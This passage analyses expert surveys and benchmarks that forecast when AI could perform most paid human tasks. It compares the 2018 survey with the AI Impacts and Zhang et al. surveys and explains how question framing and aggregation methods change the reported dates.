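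Later results are no clearer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a stronger model, has no GDPval score. Its percentage scores on other tests of professional work range from 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks, up from 30.5% for the previous model, to 95.9% on BenchCAD. The page could therefore be cited for either a high or a low figure for "work that AI can do". Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks newer models, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866. This is an Elo rating, which measures how often one competitor beats another, and its fixed point is another AI model at 1600. On the standard Elo scale, Claude's 266-point lead means it would beat that model about 82% of the time, but the rating does not measure how either model compares with a person.

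AI can score much lower on longer assignments. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, uses complete projects that freelancers had done for pay. The best AI agent at the time finished 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard, only weeks before GPT-5.2 matched experts in most GDPval comparisons. Models have improved a great deal since, so the 2.5% is out of date, but the contrast still matters because an AI system can be good at most parts of a project and fail to deliver the whole. The survey asked about tasks, which puts it closer to GDPval, although people are also paid to do freelance projects.

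Studies based on the O*NET database come closest to the survey's idea of a complete list of tasks. In these studies, people or language models typically rate how far AI could do each task or work activity. The studies cover far more of the economy than a benchmark can, but their results are judgments about AI, much like the 2018 answers, and they describe only American work. Estimates of automatable working hours also weight tasks by time, so they measure a different share from a count of unique tasks.

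Employment figures don't measure how many tasks AI can do either. The median forecast in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that US employment will be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. All three forecasts could be correct even if AI can do half of all human tasks by 2028, because employers may be slow to use it and workers may move to other tasks.

### Forecasts with clearer outcomes

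The calibration questions were easier to settle. Two were about whether level four self-driving vehicles would be available by the end of 2019 and level five by the end of 2021. A level five vehicle can drive itself anywhere a person could, and none was on sale by that deadline. The authors also asked respondents in Stockholm whether OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and those in Prague whether deepfakes would affect the coming American elections. The 2019 version does not give the respondents' probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether those who gave early dates for AI were also the better forecasters.

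Only the forecast about computing power has clearly failed. After seeing OpenAI's chart of training runs, respondents gave a probability of more than 75% that the computation used would keep doubling every 3.5 months for another ten years. Doubling at that rate multiplies computation by about 11 in one year, 145,000 in five and 21 billion in ten. If a training run cost $1 million in 2018 and computation became a hundred times cheaper by 2028, a run using 21 billion times as much computation would cost about $210 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

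Actual growth was fast but far below that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation used for AI models, estimated in 2024 that training computation for the leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Over five years, that is growth of about 1,000-fold to 3,000-fold, or roughly 1/140 to 1/50 of what the respondents thought likely. Probably few of them had calculated how much growth the line on the chart implied.

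This error matters for the rest of the survey because many respondents thought that computation drove progress. Of those surveyed, 51.2% said that AI research would go at least twice as fast if everyone had unlimited computation. The highlights of the 2020 article call extreme labour displacement "plausible within the decade" based on these answers. The share of GDPval comparisons in which AI matched experts nevertheless rose from 13.7% to 84.9% within about two years of model releases, with far less computation than the respondents had expected.

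## How the results compare with the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its 2016 forecast was an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2061. The median respondent in the 2018 survey gave an even chance that AI would be able to do 99% of human tasks by 2068. The closeness of these dates doesn't show that the surveys agree, because they asked different questions and the dates were calculated differently. When the dates are calculated in comparable ways, the 2018 respondents put what seems to be the easier milestone about a decade later than the 2016 respondents put the harder one.

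### What each question asked

AI Impacts uses two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that engineers could build machines that do each of them to a higher standard than human workers and at a lower cost. For HLMI, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also asked respondents to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury, to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption".

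| | 99% of tasks, narrow systems (2018) | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 99% of the tasks people were paid to do in 2018 | Every task | Every occupation |
| Standard | At or above a typical human | Better than human workers | Better than human workers |
| Cost | No condition | Cheaper than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| Exclusions | None | Aspects where being human is an advantage | Aspects where being human is an advantage |
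| Assumption about science | None | No major disruption | None |

The narrow version of the 99% scenario is the right one to compare with HLMI, because the HLMI question refers to "machines" in the plural and doesn't require a single system to do everything. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can surely do 99% of paid tasks as well as a typical person, so a consistent forecaster should date the 99% scenario no later than HLMI.

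The HLMI question excludes tasks that depend on the worker being human, and the 2018 question does not. If such tasks make up more than 1% of paid tasks, HLMI could arrive before AI can do 99% of them all. The 2018 respondents also had to allow for wars or collapses that might interrupt research, while AI Impacts told its respondents to assume there would be none. Both differences would make the 99% date later, but probably not by much for someone filling in a form in a few minutes.

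### The headline dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the forecasts from all three surveys. AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL, so far fewer people answered each question than took part.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents to the survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
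| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The same article gives 2136 as the 2016 survey's forecast for FAOL. The original forecast was 122 years, or 2138, but Grace and colleagues rounded it to 120 in the abstract of their 2017 paper, and someone probably added the rounded figure to 2016.

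### Why 2061 and 2068 are not comparable

AI Impacts averages its respondents' probability curves, while the 2018 dates are medians. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2060 at 95%, 90%, 60%, 5% and 0%. The median is 60%, but the two sceptics pull the mean down to 50%. For early years, the mean can instead be higher than the typical respondent's estimate, since one or two enthusiasts can lift it to 10% while most people are still near zero.

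Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, reanalysed the 2016 answers using medians of the fitted curves' parameters. The date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2061 to 2058, and the date for a 10% chance from 2025 to 2032. Averaging therefore matters more for the early dates than for the headline. (The 2018 paper blurs the distinction, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the 2016 forecast of 45 years as a median.)

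The framing of the question matters more. AI Impacts combines answers to fixed-probabilities and fixed-years questions. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (2040) and the fixed-years group after 34 (2057), although the groups were random halves of one sample. The 2018 scenarios used only fixed probabilities, so their dates should be earlier than AI Impacts' combined dates even if respondents to both surveys held the same views.

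### Medians from the same framing

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also reports the plain medians for each framing, which allows a fairer comparison. All the figures in this table are median answers to fixed-probabilities questions, in years from the survey.

| Milestone and survey | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of tasks, narrow systems (2018) | 10 | 25 | 50 |
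| HLMI (2016) | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow systems (2018) | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| FAOL (2016) | 50 | 90 | 200 |

The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI is about 2056, and the median date for a 50% chance that AI could do 99% of paid human tasks is 2068. The 99% milestone is supposedly easier, yet its date is 12 years later, even though its forecasters had seen two more years of progress. It also has the later date at a 10% chance, while at a 90% chance the two dates are the same.

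The mismatch with the 2023 survey is larger. Its fixed-probabilities group expected HLMI by 2040, earlier than the 2018 survey's median for AI that could do only 90% of tasks (2043). But the 2040 figure comes from averaged curves rather than a plain median, and AI progressed for five years between the surveys, so this comparison is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the one with the 2016 survey.

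### A 2019 survey with a 90% threshold

The survey by Zhang and colleagues asked about a milestone very close to the 2018 survey's scenario in which narrow systems can do 90% of tasks. This milestone, "human-level machine intelligence", is reached when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The relevant tasks are those in the O*NET database, except any that law or custom reserves for humans.

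The samples are also similar. Zhang and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors who had published at two machine learning conferences in 2018, one of which was the ICML meeting in Stockholm where Gruetzemacher and colleagues had recruited. Of the authors contacted, 20% responded, and 289 gave usable forecasts of human-level machine intelligence. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2034, a 50% chance by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2107. The corresponding medians in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey are 2028, 2043 and 2068.

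Part of the 17-year difference at 50% comes from framing, because Zhang and colleagues combined answers to fixed-probabilities and fixed-years questions. In their regression, the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing is −0.570 on the logarithm of the number of years. Since e^−0.570 is about 0.57, people who got that framing gave dates about 43% closer than people who got fixed years. The paper gives the figure as 57%, which mistakes either the coefficient or the remaining share for the reduction. Zhang and colleagues also warn that none of the significant results in this set of regressions would remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

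A rough adjustment is to assume that the combined forecast of 41 years lies midway between the two framings on a logarithmic scale. The fixed-probabilities group would then be at about 31 years (41 × √0.57) and the fixed-years group at about 54. An even chance after 31 years means 2050, seven years later than the 2018 survey's date. The HLAI conference attendees could account for much of the remaining gap, since they gave considerably earlier dates for 90% of tasks and Zhang and colleagues had no comparable group. Requiring AI to be better than the median worker, not just as good as a typical one, could account for a little more.

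So the 2018 survey's date for 90% of tasks fits reasonably well with a larger survey that used a better sampling method and a published list of tasks, but its date for 99% has no such support.

Zhang and colleagues also asked people who had answered in 2016 about HLMI again, using the original wording. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the combined date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. This shift came mainly from the 22 people who were given fixed years, whose median probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The other 27, who were given fixed probabilities, gave a median of 40 years, down from 47 in 2016. The overall change was not statistically significant, and with groups this small it could easily be due to chance.

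### Why the 99% date might be so late

Nobody has tested why the 99% scenario came out later than HLMI, so any explanation is conjecture. The difference in samples doesn't explain it, because including the HLAI attendees made the 2018 medians earlier. Discarding answers that counted as "never" also made them earlier. Without these two effects, the gap between the 99% date and the 2016 survey's date for HLMI would probably have been even larger.

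The ascending order of the 2018 scenarios is a more likely explanation, because the AI Impacts respondents dated HLMI without first dating lower thresholds. The 2016 and 2019 surveys make this more plausible. With the same aggregation method, researchers in 2016 gave an even chance of machines doing *every* task by 2058, and researchers in 2019 gave an even chance of machines doing *more than 90%* of tasks by 2060. Lowering the threshold made no visible difference when each group saw only one. The 2018 respondents saw both 90% and 99%, and their median dates for the two are 25 years apart.

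People asked about a single threshold may picture "AI that can do roughly everything" and pay little attention to the exact percentage. If so, the 2018 survey had an advantage, because asking about several thresholds made people think about the difference between them. But the size of the gap between their answers may reflect the layout of the form as much as any view about the last tasks to be automated.

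The AI Impacts results contain a much larger version of this puzzle. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet in the combined forecasts, FAOL comes 77 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after in 2022 and 69 years after in 2023. In the 2016 fixed-years framing, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. The median date for automating the job of AI researcher was also 50 years away, ten years after the median for machines that do every task better than people.

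Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They mention that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and that the FAOL question came at the end of a series. Respondents had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last. In 2023, the most common choices were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Many respondents therefore seem to have thought of work much like their own.

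In both the 2018 survey and the FAOL series, people considered easier milestones before the hardest one, and the final date was later than the date for HLMI when it was asked about on its own. Thinking of particular jobs probably has a stronger effect than thinking of percentages, which would explain why the median for FAOL is 90 years and the median for 99% of tasks is only 50. Alternatively, people may give hasty answers about HLMI and better ones once they have considered specific obstacles. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right, because the milestones are still in the future.

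One response is to treat HLMI and FAOL as two attempts to measure the same belief. Tom Adamczewski did this in a 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 survey, combining the answers on both milestones and using medians instead of means. This gave a 50% chance by 2073. That is a reasonable summary if the milestones differ only in wording, but few respondents may have given a similar answer to either question.

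### How later summaries use the survey

Later writers have tended to classify the 2018 survey as one about human-level AI. Zhang and colleagues list it among earlier surveys that asked about "a form of HLMI", although Gruetzemacher and colleagues deliberately kept such terms out of their questionnaire. The overview of expert timelines on the website Our World in Data presents the 99% result as a forecast of human-level AI by 2068 and leaves out the 90% result.

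The choice is defensible, since 99% is the closest of the 2018 thresholds to "every task", but the date depends heavily on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues put the threshold for *human-level* machine intelligence at 90%, and on that definition the 2018 survey's date is 2043. The 2018 survey's own definition of transformative AI starts at 50% of economically useful work, which would point to 2028 if the share of tasks is an acceptable proxy for the share of work. A reader who sees only 2068 will think the respondents expected major change to be half a century away, when the median respondent expected AI to be able to do half of paid human tasks within ten years.

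The selection also affects how the survey compares with other forecasts. Grace and colleagues collect several from 2021 to 2023, some about artificial general intelligence and some about transformative AI. The median years are 2040 for Ajeya Cotra, 2043 for the forecasting group Samotsvety and 2060 for Holden Karnofsky. 2043 is within the range of these medians, while 2068 is later than all three.

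### Forecasts since 2018

The 2018 survey took place while expert forecasts were changing little. AI Impacts' date for an even chance of HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. In the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, which took place after the launch of ChatGPT, that date moved 13 years closer and the date for FAOL moved 48 years closer. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues, up from two in 2022, but people from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest, so the change in the sample doesn't explain the shift.

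Such a large revision in so short a time suggests that the earlier dates were based on little firm knowledge. But researchers' forecasts are not always too late. Zhang and colleagues checked the narrower milestones from 2016, such as beating professional testers at all Atari games. The 2016 respondents gave that a 50% chance of happening by late 2033, and DeepMind's Agent57 surpassed the human benchmark for Atari in March 2020. Across the whole list, however, the 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be met by the start of 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted two. That count is a minimum, because others may have been feasible but untried.

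The answers to the 2023 survey are now three years old, and its date for a 10% chance of HLMI is next year. Grace and colleagues report that the median year forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Metaculus forecasters are not a sample of AI researchers, and their target is not a share of tasks, so their forecasts do not directly update the 2018 survey. But 2031 is only three years after the 2018 respondents' date for half of human tasks, and 12 years before their date for 90%.
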